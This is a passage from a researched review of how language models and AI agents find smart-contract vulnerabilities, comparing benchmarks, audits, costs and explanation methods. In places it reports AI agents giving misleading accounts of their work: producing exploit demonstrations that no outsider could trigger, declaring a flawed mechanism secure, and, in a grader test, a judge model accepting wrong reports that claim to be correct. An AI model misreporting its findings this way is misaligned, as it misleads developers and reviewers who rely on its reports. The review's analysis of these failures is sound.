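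GPT-4 also made the opposite mistake, reporting possible overflows because a contract didn't use SafeMath, a library for checked arithmetic, even when the contract did no arithmetic. It appears to have treated the missing library as the flaw.

More context helps with the first kind of mistake. When Gao and colleagues also showed the model the other functions that change the same variables, the false-positive rate fell from 47% to 21% on attacked contracts and from 53% to 38% on Web3Bugs. But they switched from one prompt to several rounds of prompting at the same time, so the extra code may not explain the whole drop.

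About half of GPT-4's false alarms came from misreading what the code was for. In one example, GPT-4 reported an overflow in a deposit function that adds `msg.value`, the amount of ether sent with a transaction, to a customer's balance. The balance variable can hold numbers up to about 10^77, far more than all the ether in existence even when counted in its smallest unit, so no deposit could make it overflow.

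A model could avoid that mistake by knowing how Ethereum works, but avoiding others requires knowledge of the particular project. A function's code may not show whether strangers should be able to call it. GPT-4 reported that a simple deposit contract lacked access control, though such a contract may have no owner and need no owner-only functions. Errors like this probably contribute to the 67% false-positive rate for that class. A better model would not fully solve the problem unless it also had the project's documentation or could ask the developers.

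Seven of LogicScan's false alarms were about a missing check that the Solidity compiler now adds automatically. For instance, if a withdrawal exceeds the balance, the subtraction fails and cancels the transaction, even without a `require` statement. People made the same mistake in the EVMbench label about `close()`.

Solidity 0.8's built-in overflow check can also lead models to miss real flaws. When Xiao and colleagues asked models to explain why they had answered "no" on arithmetic flaws in newer contracts, the explanations mainly cited this check. But arithmetic flaws also include wrong calculations, which the compiler can't detect. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found only three of the 15 arithmetic flaws.

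**Unusual but harmless designs** accounted for 38 of LogicScan's 75 false alarms. Most contracts for NFTs (tokens that represent unique items) stop owners from authorising themselves to manage their own tokens. One contract allowed it, and LogicScan reported the missing check. But owners can already manage their own tokens, so the extra permission changes nothing.

Gao and colleagues argue that auditors can still use such reports to see where a design departs from common practice. That may be useful in a full audit, but a developer who gets many of these reports will probably see them as noise. The share is also specific to LogicScan, which is built to look for departures from common practice.

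Some reports counted as false alarms describe real issues that nobody exploited. In another contract described by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly reported that anyone could make themselves the owner and that the owner could set any customer's balance at will. Only the first issue had an entry in the CVE register, so the second counted as a false positive.

An auditor might well have reported both. Giving an administrator too much power was the most common finding in the audit reports that Zhang and colleagues collected. The same alarm can therefore count as right in one dataset and wrong in another. Some of the 740 false alarms from 2023 may have been counted as false only because the answer key was limited to the flaws behind known attacks.

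### Do conventional tools raise fewer false alarms?

Conventional tools also make many mistakes. Abdelaziz and colleagues tested Slither and five other analysers that don't use language models on the 653 contracts in ScBench. Mythril, Osiris and Oyente use symbolic execution, which works out what inputs would lead a program down each path. Confuzzius combines this with fuzzing, which runs the program on many generated inputs. Each cell gives the share of flaws missed, followed by the false-positive rate. (The table leaves out Dlva, the sixth tool.)

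| Tool | Reentrancy | Unprotected self-destruct | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confuzzius | 2%, 9% | 67%, 4% | – |
| Slither | 1%, 18% | 49%, 26% | – |
| Oyente | 3%, 27% | – | 29%, 22% |
| Osiris | 3%, 29% | – | 13%, 20% |
| Mythril | 80%, 7% | 70%, 4% | 89%, 0% |

Confuzzius has no entry for arithmetic because its published figures contradict each other. No tool did well on all the classes it covered. On reentrancy, all five had a lower false-positive rate than GPT-4's 43%, and four of them, including Confuzzius, found the flaw about as well as GPT-4 or better.

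These figures come from different contracts, though, so they don't show that the older tools are better. ScBench's labelling rule for reentrancy is also close to the pattern rule-based tools detect, which probably helped Slither. Slither took about a second per contract for reentrancy, while Confuzzius took more than nine minutes and Mythril twelve.

These tools would also raise mostly false alarms when flaws are rare. If one contract in 100 were reentrant and the tools' error rates stayed the same, about 5% of Slither's alarms and 10% of Confuzzius's would be real.

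Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2023 by running 14 conventional tools on the same contracts as the GPT models. The GPT models had a slightly higher F1 than the tools in four of the seven vulnerability classes and a lower one in the other three. Two of those four were denial of service and front-running, where GPT-4's F1 was only 13% and 16%, so the tools must have been very poor at finding those flaws.

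Language models have their clearest advantage on business-logic flaws, which often have no fixed pattern to search for. In Gao and colleagues' two sets of flawed contracts, Slither found one of 204 flaws and raised 626 false alarms. GPT-5.2 alone found 95 with fewer false alarms, and LogicScan did better still. Slither wasn't designed to find most of these flaws, and some of its alarms may have correctly reported other problems. On the well-audited TOP200 contracts, which the team assumed to be sound, Slither raised 53 false alarms, GPT-5.2 raised 40 and LogicScan raised 18. GPTScan raised only 12, but it misses most real flaws.

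## Do the models follow a contract's logic or its surface cues?

A model might flag `withdraw()` because the function sends the payment before updating the balance, or because functions with that name often appear near the word "reentrancy" in the model's training data. On an ordinary test, the model would give the same correct answer for either reason. A paired test distinguishes the two by also giving the model a nearly identical, repaired version of `withdraw()`, in which it should not report reentrancy.

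A model that always gives both versions the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, no better than guessing. To score higher, a model has to flag flawed versions more often than repaired ones. A high score shows that the answers depend on the changed lines, but the model could have learned the safe order of those lines as a pattern, without working out what a second call would do.

### Five experiments on 88 pairs

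In May 2026, Susan and colleagues tested 15 models on 88 such pairs (176 contracts), covering 49 types of flaw. They ran three of the models both through an online service and in compressed form on a laptop, for 18 set-ups in total. They left out models that cost more than $5 per million tokens, including flagships such as Claude 4.5 Opus, so the results don't cover the strongest models available at the time.

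The basic prompt told the model to act as a senior auditor and asked for a security analysis, without listing any flaws. The scoring program then checked whether the pair's flaw was among the findings and ignored everything else. One version of Grok 4.1 returned 803 findings for the 176 contracts, and most of those findings had no effect on its score. The false-positive rates below therefore count a false alarm only when the model reports the pair's flaw in the repaired version.

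In the original suite, the file name or the relevant function's name reveals the flaw that the pair is about. Susan and colleagues renamed contracts, functions and variables to remove these hints and used the renamed code in four of the five experiments. The table averages the published counts over all 18 set-ups.

| Names | Prompt | Slither's report included? | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
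|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Basic | No | 52% | 29% | 0.616 |
| Changed | Basic | No | 31% | 23% | 0.539 |
| Changed | Chain-of-thought | No | 23% | 16% | 0.531 |
| Changed | Basic | Yes | 38% | 24% | 0.570 |
| Changed | Chain-of-thought | Yes | 29% | 14% | 0.575 |

### What the names contributed

Renaming lowered balanced accuracy by about 0.08, roughly two thirds of the models' original 0.116 margin over chance. The best set-up, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, fell from 0.72 to 0.57, and no other set-up scored above 0.57 on the renamed code.

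Susan and colleagues call this lexical bias, meaning that the models rely on wording rather than what the code does. The models clearly depended on the names, but the results don't show that they ignored the logic. Both versions of a pair contain the name of the flaw, so a model that only repeated it would flag both and stay at 0.5. With the original names, however, the models found many more real flaws and raised only slightly more false alarms. The models may have used the names as a hint about what to look for and then checked the code to some extent.

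The scoring may also have exaggerated the drop. The program matches findings to flaws by comparing their wording, and Susan and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a correct finding with unusual phrasing. They argue that the real drop is therefore probably larger than the measured one. But when the flaw's official name appears in the code, a model is likely to use it in the report, which would make correct findings easier to match in the first experiment than in the others.

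Some of the 49 flaws are also minor, such as dead code or single quotes around a string. An auditor with no hint might notice them but not think they're worth reporting.

Names can also help a model recall memorised code. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the output of ordinary programs, which doesn't depend on variable names. Replacing the names with placeholders lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 83% to 76% on a set of competitive-programming solutions. The team then changed the inputs so that the correct outputs changed too. GPT-4o still gave the old output in 13 cases with the original names, but in only five with visually confusing names. Susan and colleagues' suite has been public since 2024, so some of their models may have recognised it by its names.

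### Names as evidence of intent

There is a good case for letting a model use names. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, describe names as "often useful rather than spurious by default", and note that human programmers rely on them too. They think the better question is what a model does when a name is missing or contradicts the code. In their tests, models often described what a misleading name suggested instead of what the program did. The models were old, and none of the tasks involved smart contracts.

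How much names should matter depends on the flaw. Renaming `withdraw()` to `f1()` and `balances` to `m1` still leaves the payment before the update, so a careful reader could find the reentrancy. Names matter more for access control. A function called `setInterestRate()` probably shouldn't be open to every caller, but if it were called `f7()`, a reader would have little indication of who should be allowed to call it. A model that stops reporting missing access control after renaming may have lost information it needed.

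In *SmartInv*, Wang, Pei and Yang (2024) similarly distinguish flaws that can be detected from source code alone, such as reentrancy and integer overflow, from those that also require natural language, such as comments and documentation. They put price manipulation and most other flaws related to a contract's purpose in the second group. Of the 5,302 contracts they studied, 99% contained text about the code's logic or expected behaviour. The classification supports their own tool, which uses both code and natural language, but it is sensible because a comment may specify a requirement that is missing from the code, such as the range a price should stay within.

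Ignoring such text makes a detector more stable. *LLMxCPG* (2025) presents a detector for ordinary software that extracts only the execution paths, so deleting all the comments doesn't change its results, but it also can't use anything the comments explain. A renaming test can measure how much a model's answers depend on wording, but it can't determine how much they should depend on it.

### Does reasoning help?

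The chain-of-thought prompt had almost no average effect on balanced accuracy, lowering it by 0.008 without Slither's report and raising it by 0.005 when the report was included. Some models improved by about 0.04, which is seven contracts out of 176, while others lost up to 0.06. Recall and the false-positive rate both fell, so the prompt mainly made the models flag fewer contracts as vulnerable.

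This is weak evidence about reasoning, because the longer prompt also changed what the models were supposed to report. Its instructions were to identify conditions that must always hold, look for transactions that could break them, and return only realistic, exploitable risks. A model that followed the last instruction would leave out dead code, and the scoring would count that as a missed flaw. Formatting failures also affected the results. GPT Oss 120b returned unusable output for 136 of the 176 contracts under this prompt, which largely explains its recall of 7%.

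The study includes four pairs of models in which one reasons by default and the other doesn't. Two pairs are from Qwen, and one each is from Grok and DeepSeek. On the renamed contracts with the basic prompt, the reasoning model scored 0.02 to 0.06 higher in every pair, but all eight models stayed close to chance.

Models did much better on a test with a narrower question. For *Reentrancy Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Ressi, Spanò and colleagues (2026) wrote 143 contracts of under 30 lines, with safe and vulnerable variants of most scenarios. Some contracts pay with `send` instead of `call`. In others, a reentrancy lock protects the withdrawal function but not another function that changes the same balances. Familiar names and patterns help little here because they occur in both safe and vulnerable variants.

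| Tool or model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.63 |
| Slither | 0.74 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.79 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 0.82 |
| GPT Oss 20b (reasoning) | 0.87 |

GPT Oss 20b was also in Susan and colleagues' study, where it scored only 0.53 to 0.56 on the renamed contracts with the basic prompt. That result can be roughly compared with the 0.87 because about half of the contracts in each test were flawed. A model that scores 0.87 on such similar contracts can evidently do more than react to names.

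The difference probably has a lot to do with the task. Ressi and colleagues asked only about reentrancy and gave the models an informal version of their own labeling procedure, which explained external calls, later changes to the contract's state, and locks. Susan and colleagues' models had to identify which of many possible flaws the test was about. A model that does well when given a definition of reentrancy might not check for it unaided, or be able to apply an equally clear definition to a flaw in business logic.

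### Adding Slither's report

Giving the models Slither's report raised balanced accuracy by 0.032 with the basic prompt and by 0.044 with the chain-of-thought prompt. The models also repeated Slither's findings far more often than they had reported them on their own. For the thinking version of Qwen3 30b, matching findings rose by 354%.

The chain-of-thought prompt told the models to try to disprove Slither's findings. Susan and colleagues report that many instead wrote plausible arguments for them. DeepSeek R1 14b had 276% more matches under this prompt. The researchers compare such a model to a mirror, and warn that an agent that can't question its tools adds little to an audit.

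But more agreement with Slither isn't necessarily a fault, since Slither is sometimes right. With the tool's report, Qwen3 30b found 30 of the 88 flaws instead of 17, and its false positives rose only from nine to ten. DeepSeek R1 14b found 26 instead of 15 under the chain-of-thought prompt, and its false positives fell from 13 to ten. These two models, which Susan and colleagues use to illustrate the bias, were among those that benefited most from the report.

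If a model copied a false alarm from Slither about some other flaw, the scoring program would ignore it, but a developer would have to deal with it. None of the five experiments scored Slither alone on the same pairs, so the models may have gained simply by passing on findings that a developer could get from Slither for free. Susan and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, giving models the facts that Slither computes about the code, such as the possible paths through a function, instead of its conclusions.

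### False alarms and false assurances

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) tests whether models check what a tool reports about C and C++ code. Liu and Gao took 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, wrote their own analyser, and altered some of its notes, so they knew which notes were true. The study covers 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

Each function came with no notes, true notes or false ones. A false assurance describes a vulnerable function as having a check it lacks. In one example, the note cites line 12 as the check that an array index isn't negative, but line 12 only returns an error code. A false alarm describes a repaired function as lacking a check it has. The model could detect either kind of false note by reading the function. For `withdraw()`, a comparable false assurance would be that the function sets the balance to zero before sending the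 payment.

True notes hardly helped. Showing all of them raised accuracy by 0.02, which could be chance. The false notes had different effects depending on their direction, as the first four configurations show:

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged: true notes, false assurance | Repaired functions passed: true notes, false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75%, 64% | 67%, 79% |
| deepseek-flash, reasoning | 87%, 90% | 37%, 55% |
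| deepseek-v4-pro, reasoning | 97%, 83% | 29%, 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88%, 87% | 31%, 39% |

False assurances that a check was present made two of the four models miss more flaws, though the drop for deepseek-v4-pro is uncertain because it rests on only 29 functions. False alarms about missing checks did no harm and sometimes helped. Models tend to look for a check described as missing, find it and pass the function, but they more often accept an assurance that the check is present without looking for it.

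Accuracy can hide this tendency in a model that flags nearly everything, because a false alarm can hardly push it further. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes about the same operations:

asymmetry = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

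The first bracket uses vulnerable functions and the second uses repaired ones. A positive result means false assurances were more persuasive. Liu and Gao devised the measure after seeing the first four configurations, so they wrote down their prediction before testing it on seven new models. The average asymmetry was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24. Detection fell by 19 percentage points for the two worst-affected models, glm-5.2 and kimi-k3. But neither kind of false note had much effect on kimi-k2.6, which flags most functions anyway.

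The models seem to miss false assurances largely because they don't check them against the code. During ordinary audits, deepseek-chat disputed at least 28% of false assurances and 80% of false alarms. When a separate prompt asked it to verify each claim against the code, it rejected 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms. It also wrongly rejected 45% of true warnings.

These results seem to conflict with those of Susan and colleagues, whose models readily repeated Slither's alarms. But that study didn't separate correct matches from incorrect ones, and Slither's report hardly changed the rate at which models flagged the repaired contracts. The tasks also differed. A model can easily add a doubtful warning to an open-ended list, but it has to accept or reject the warning when it must give a single verdict of "safe" or "vulnerable".

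A false claim that code is safe may therefore be the greater danger for systems that combine a model with program analysis. Slither mostly produces warnings, but a combined system might also give the model claims that a lock protects a function or that only the owner can call it. If such a claim is wrong, the model may skip the flawed code. A report with no warnings might have a similar effect, although neither study tested this.

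Instructions to be careful did not reliably solve the problem. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection under false assurances by 18 percentage points on the first set of functions, but by only eight points on a second set, a gain that could have been chance. Using a separate model call to check every claim, then telling the auditing model which ones the code contradicted, worked better. On new functions, this raised the detection rate from 54% to 66% for deepseek-chat and from 78% to 84% for qwen-plus, though the qwen-plus gain could have been chance.

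Nobody has shown that the asymmetry or the remedy carries over to Solidity. Liu and Gao tested short functions in isolation, but whether an assurance about a smart contract is true often depends on code elsewhere. To verify that a lock prevents reentrancy, for example, the checking model would need the code of every other function that uses the same balances.

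## How well do current AI agents find the flaws in a whole project?

In most of the tests described so far, a model gives a verdict on one function or file. An auditor starts with a whole repository, which may contain thousands of lines of code in many files. An agent can work through a repository much as an auditor does. Its scaffold, the software around the model, provides tools to list files, search the code and run tests. The model picks an action, reads the result, picks the next action, and eventually writes a report.

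An agent with access to the whole project can avoid some of the guesswork, because it can look up the other functions that a reentrancy lock has to cover. But it also has to decide where to look and when to stop. OpenAI found that agents sometimes stop after finding one flaw instead of checking the rest of the code.

Some systems make part of that decision in advance. Heimdallr, the auditing system that Hu and colleagues built, first uses Slither to map which functions call each other or share stored data. It then groups closely connected functions and gives the model the contracts for one group at a time. This keeps related code together even when it is in different files.

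*The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes how the Ethereum Foundation divides the search for flaws among many agents. Some turn the code into specific claims to test, such as that the program trusts a value for too long. Others try to prove one claim each, check the results independently, or look for parts of the code that nobody has covered.

### How EVMbench scores a report

EVMbench, released in February 2026, leaves these choices to the agent. In its detection mode, the agent gets a repository and instructions to look only for flaws that could cause users to lose money. It must write its report in one uninterrupted run.

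A second model, GPT-5, then compares the report with each known flaw in that project. According to *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026), the audit firm Nethermind's account of its own tests, a match requires the same underlying flaw, in the same code path, with the same fix. The wording can differ, so a warning that `withdraw()` pays out before it updates the balance would match even without the word "reentrancy".

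The main score is recall against these known flaws. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection score at launch, 45.6%. In the other two modes, agents repair the code or attack a copy of it on a private test blockchain. GPT-5.3-Codex fixed 41.5% of the flaws and exploited 72%.

Peng and colleagues tested the judge with altered reports. GPT-5 accepted all 120 that still described the right flaw, three of 120 that didn't, and four of 120 wrong reports that began with a claim to be correct. These errors slightly favour the agents but are small compared with the differences between agents.

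A bigger problem is that extra findings don't affect the score. An agent that reports three known flaws and nothing else gets the same recall as one that reports them along with a hundred false alarms. EVMbench can't count every extra finding as wrong, because its answer key contains only selected high-severity flaws. Nethermind's *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the original audits contained other findings too. So the unmatched findings may include lesser flaws that the auditors reported, in addition to the false alarms and the flaws the auditors missed, which OpenAI can't tell apart. As a result, the agents' precision is unknown.

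The later version of the benchmark has 117 flaws instead of 120, and its top exploit score on OpenAI's page is 71.0% instead of 72.2%. The difference is consistent with the removal of one fully solved task. The launch score was 17.33 points out of 24, and without such a task it would be 16.33 out of 23, or 71.0%.

The change makes little difference to detection. Claude Opus 4.6's score would be between 44% and 47%, instead of 45.6%, depending on whether it had found the three missing flaws. The labels that OpenZeppelin disputes and the possible memorisation of public audits are larger uncertainties. According to Yukseloglu (2026), in *EVMbench*, some tasks come from unreleased contracts, but most don't.

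### The same benchmark with 26 configurations

At launch, OpenAI mostly tested each model with its own maker's scaffold, so a good score could have come from either the model or the scaffold. Peng and colleagues separated the two by testing 26 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning effort (how long a model thinks before it answers). The best result hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.6 found 57 of the 120 flaws (47.5%), and the next-best configuration found 45.

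The team compared OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, with the model makers' own scaffolds on three models. OpenCode did better in five of six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, found 43 flaws with OpenCode and 37 with Anthropic's Claude Code.

That is suggestive, but most configurations ran only once, and five points amounts to six flaws. If the scaffold made no difference, OpenCode would still win at least five of six comparisons about 11% of the time. Four of the six comparisons also used the same model, GPT-5.3-Codex, at different effort levels.

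More reasoning effort did not reliably help. GPT-5.2 found 24% of the flaws at the lowest setting and 28% at the highest, while GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's scaffold found 27.5% at the lowest and 25% at the highest. Model version mattered much more. Gemini 3 Pro found 17% of the flaws, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released three months later, found 35%.

A scaffold designed for auditing may improve detection more than a general one. Nethermind reports that its own product, AuditAgent, found 67% of the flaws, compared with 47% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 38% for GPT-5.2. Three of the 40 projects were also in the firm's internal benchmark, which may have raised AuditAgent's score slightly. The comparison figures also vary between studies, and GPT-5.2 never exceeded 28% in Peng and colleagues' tests.

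AuditAgent had done much worse in 2025, when Nethermind compared it with the firm's own audits. It found about 30% of the issues the auditors had reported, and up to 50% in some projects. The gap between the two results doesn't measure how much AuditAgent improved, because the projects were different and EVMbench includes only serious flaws.

Peng and colleagues also examined which flaws were easy or hard to find. All 26 configurations scored on one project, and most did well where the flaw was a missing access check or simple reentrancy. They did badly on subtle rounding errors, states that become inconsistent over several steps, and rules specific to one product.

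One of the hard flaws, which only Claude Opus 4.6 reported, was in a Coinbase wallet. An owner could sign an instruction to remove another owner by their position in a list, and the same signature worked on several blockchains. Since the lists could differ between chains, the instruction might remove the wrong person on another chain.

In another project, Sequence, no configuration found either of the two known flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 listed the mechanism behind one of them as secure. EVMbench scores this the same as not mentioning the mechanism, but it is worse for developers because it gives them a reason not to check it.

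### Thefts that the models could not have read about

The team then tested eight configurations on its 22 thefts from after mid-February 2026. The table compares the results with EVMbench:

| Configuration | EVMbench | Later thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 65.0% (13 of 20) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools | 37.5% | 30.0% (6 of 20) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 55.0% (11 of 20) |
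| GPT-5.3-Codex, low effort | 27.5% | 54.5% (12 of 22) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, highest effort | 25.0% | 50.0% (11 of 22) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 22.5% | 59.1% (13 of 22) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium effort | 21.7% | 45.5% (10 of 22) |
| GLM-5 | 20.8% | 42.9% (9 of 21) |

Peng and colleagues conclude that rankings are unstable. This holds for Gemini, which dropped from second place to last, and for GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort, which rose from sixth to second. The other six stayed in the same order. GLM-5 was next to last both times, 25th of 26 and then 7th of eight, though the paper describes this as a rise.

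Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort both found 13 flaws. Claude's percentage is higher, at 65%, only because two of its cases ended in timeouts or grading failures and didn't count. If they had counted as misses, both models would have scored 59%.

All or nearly all of the eight agents found the flaw in six of the thefts. Each of these flaws lay within a single function and involved a clear mistake in arithmetic or control flow. No agent found the flaw in four other thefts, and only one agent found it in five more. The hard cases mostly involved several contracts, or assumptions about an outside service.

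All of these models are now several releases old. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published an EVMbench detection score for its newer models, so the early-2026 figures are weak evidence of how well current agents do.

### Eight old audits, tested twice

The best evidence on newer models comes from Dedaub, a firm that sells smart-contract audits. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* (November 2026) describes how the firm gave agents the code from eight projects that its own staff had already audited. Six were in Solidity, one was in the language Move, and one was for the TON blockchain. The projects ranged from a few hundred lines to more than 12,000, and each had taken two to four auditors between 4 and 30 working days.

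The auditors' reports contained 61 serious bugs, of which 8 were critical, 14 high and 39 medium. The agents saw neither the reports nor any hints. The agents included leading models with a single short prompt, models with checklists, public tools that combine scanners with a model, and Dedaub's own elaborate pipelines, which map the project, look for flaws in parallel and try to prove each one before reporting it.

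Dedaub ran the test in June 2026 and again in the autumn with newer models. On the Solidity projects, which had 22 of the serious bugs, the results improved a lot:

| Share of the 22 bugs found | June | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all agents | 23% | 45% |
| Model with a plain prompt | 23% | 45% |
| Best purpose-built agent | 40% | 60% |
| All agents together | 59% | 73% |

The median agent therefore went from finding about five bugs to finding ten in roughly four months. Mansouri attributes most of the improvement to the models, and notes that a single prompt to Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra now beats June's full pipelines. There are so few bugs, though, that a lead of 45% to 40% is a difference of about one bug.

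The combined figure for all agents counts a bug if at least one agent found it. It measures what current methods can find together, but a customer would have to run every agent and sort through all their reports to get that result.

Across all eight projects, the agents together found 32 of the 61 bugs. They did much better on the most severe ones:

| Severity | In the auditors' reports | Found by at least one agent |
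|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 |
| High | 14 | 11 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 |

Mansouri's explanation is that the agents catch obvious bugs but miss subtle ones. The medium bugs they missed tended to involve business logic, accounting or the project's own specification. This fits what Peng and colleagues found, but the choice of projects also matters. The Move project alone had 28 serious bugs, and the agents found only nine of them, up from three in June. If that count covers all agents together, at least 14 of the 24 medium bugs they missed were in this one project. Unfamiliarity with Move may therefore explain part of the weakness.

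The agents also found 16 serious bugs that Dedaub's auditors had missed, two of high severity and 14 of medium. Of the 77 serious bugs now known, including the original 61, the auditors found 79% and the agents combined found 62%. EVMbench would not have counted the 16 new bugs, so a recall score based on human findings can make an agent look worse than it is.

Each agent ran only once in these tests, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between runs. One bug changes the overall figure by 1.6 percentage points and the Solidity figure by 4.5. The heaviest pipeline scored highest, but in the autumn Dedaub had run it on only four of the six Solidity projects. If any of the old reports were public, newer models might have been trained on them, which would exaggerate the improvement.

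Dedaub also has an interest in the conclusion that AI agents can't replace an audit, but it published 16 serious bugs that its own staff had missed, which doesn't make the firm look good. The original audits took place before Dedaub used AI in its work, so the test compares people alone with agents alone and doesn't measure what they could find together.

### What these tests reveal about false alarms

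Dedaub's team looked at each agent's ten most severe findings per project. On average, 4.5 were already in the auditors' report and 1.1 were new serious bugs, so at least 56% were real. That is far higher than the 18% precision of GPT-5.2 alone in Gao and colleagues' tests, although the two studies counted different things.

The 4.5 must include minor bugs, because all the agents together matched only 32 serious ones, or four per project. The agents rated the remaining 4.4 findings as low-severity or informational. The figures don't show how many of these were correct, because the team manually reviewed only findings rated medium or above. The breakdown also includes no findings that were rated serious but turned out to be false. It would be surprising if there were none, so the published summary probably omits them. Findings below the top ten may well be less reliable too.

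According to Nethermind, AuditAgent's complete reports on EVMbench's 40 projects first contained 3,230 findings, which a validation step reduced to 798. Recall fell from 74% to 67%, so the step discarded about eight of the 120 known flaws along with more than 2,400 other findings.

| | Before validation | After validation |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 3,230 | 798 |
| Findings per project | 81 | 20 |
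| Known flaws found | about 89 | about 80 |
| Share of findings that match a known flaw | about 3% | about 10% |

The last row assumes one finding for each known flaw. Nethermind's article explains that some of the discarded findings may have been real flaws outside the answer key, so the data don't support a caption in the article that describes the reduction as cutting false positives by 75%. For the same reason, 10% is a lower limit on precision.

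Nethermind recommends SCABench, a different benchmark from Abdelaziz and colleagues' ScBench. SCABench includes every finding from each audit contest, so evaluators can estimate precision as well as recall. But it would still count a correct finding as false if all the contestants had missed the bug, just as Dedaub's auditors missed 16 serious bugs.

Hu and colleagues report that Heimdallr reached an F1 score of 0.62 on real projects, far higher than the scores of the earlier academic tools they tested. F1 takes false alarms into account. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the system's own developers.

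At the Ethereum Foundation, Baxevanis found that most of the agents' candidate findings were wrong, duplicates or out of scope. The agents work mainly on the software and cryptography that run the network, as well as on contracts. Baxevanis gives no acceptance rate because it depends so much on the target. Almost no findings in mature, heavily audited code survive checking, while more do in code that people have examined less.

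The Foundation accepts a finding only if it comes with a demonstration that someone else can run against the real code. But agents can produce misleading demonstrations. Some call an internal function with a value that no outsider could supply, because an earlier check would reject it. Others cause a crash that happens only in a test build. Someone therefore has to check both that the demonstration runs and that it represents a realistic attack.

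### What a run costs

The cost of running an agent varies enormously, but even the most expensive one is cheap compared with people:

| Method | Approximate cost per 10,000 lines |
|---|---|
| Heimdallr with the open model GPT Oss 120b | $2.31 |
| Single prompt to a leading model (Dedaub) | $13 to $22 |
| Earlier cloud-based agents (Hu and colleagues) | $15 to $50 |
| Dedaub's heaviest pipeline | $756 |
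| Professional audit | $25,000 |

The last figure is an extrapolation from the $2,500 per thousand lines that Hu and colleagues give for a small project. They estimate that a full audit of a medium-sized financial protocol costs $70,000 to $150,000 or more.

Heimdallr is cheap to run because it uses a small model. Hu and colleagues found that simply replacing GPT-5 with GPT Oss 120b in an auditing agent cut recall by 60% to 80%, so they designed Heimdallr's grouping and checking steps to compensate. In its best contest, Heimdallr found 92% of the flaws and would have ranked 19th among 548 human auditors. It also reconstructed 17 of 20 attacks that took place after June 2025. These are the paper's most favourable results. Its authors offer Heimdallr as a service, and three of them work for the trading firm Amber Group.

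Dedaub reports that its heaviest pipeline cost at least 34 times as much as a single prompt. It also reports that the best purpose-built agent found 60% of the 22 serious Solidity bugs and a plain model found 45%, a difference of about three bugs. For a contract that will hold millions of dollars, finding one more serious bug could easily justify the price, but a developer who wants to check every change would probably choose the single prompt.

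None of the agents' prices includes the time people spend checking the findings. If an agent reports 20 findings per project, as AuditAgent did after validation, and each takes half an hour to check, the review adds ten hours of skilled work. That would cost far more than running a single prompt, and perhaps more than Dedaub's heaviest pipeline.

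## What forms can an explanation of a finding take?

A developer given only the label "reentrancy" has to look for the flaw almost from scratch. An explanation can shorten that search or send the developer to the wrong part of the code.

### Correct, faithful and plausible

A correct explanation establishes the finding with true statements about the code. A faithful one reflects what led the model to its output, and a plausible one convinces the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often confuse faithfulness and plausibility.

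Suppose a model flags `withdraw()` only because of the function's name. It could come with any of these explanations:

| Explanation | Correct | Faithful | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 3 pays before line 5 clears the balance, so the caller can withdraw twice | Yes | No | Yes |
| The function has the name `withdraw` | No | Yes | No |
| Line 5 clears the balance even if the payment fails, so customers lose money | No | No | Yes |

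The second explanation is true but doesn't establish a flaw. The third is false because line 4 cancels the transaction when the payment fails, though a hurried reader might accept it.

A developer can use the first explanation to repair the function without knowing anything about the model. Someone deciding whether to trust the model on the next hundred contracts needs the second, because it shows that the model reacts to names. Explaining a finding to a developer is therefore different from studying the model's internals. One basic test of an explanation of the internals is to randomise the model's parameters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), citing earlier work, points out that if the explanation stays the same, it contains no information about the model.

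Readers can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by how good it looks. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help people make better decisions, but they would never show what the model had used.

### Highlighted code and Shapley values

Attribution methods score each part of the input by its importance, and software can display the scores as coloured tokens or lines. Attention weights require the least extra computation, because many models already compute them. They control how much information from each token the model mixes into its representation of another. *Ai-Driven Vulnerability Analysis in Smart Contracts* (2025), a survey, shows a map with high weights on `msg.sender`, `require` and `transfer`, and interprets them as a likely sign of access control or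 a transfer of funds. But `msg.sender` and `require` appear in both the flawed and the repaired `withdraw()`, so highlighting them doesn't help a developer tell the two versions apart.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, measure how the model's score changes as parts of the input are added:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are present. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The result is the average amount that feature i adds to the score, over every order in which the features could be added.

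Suppose a model gives these scores for reentrancy:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| External call alone | 0.4 |
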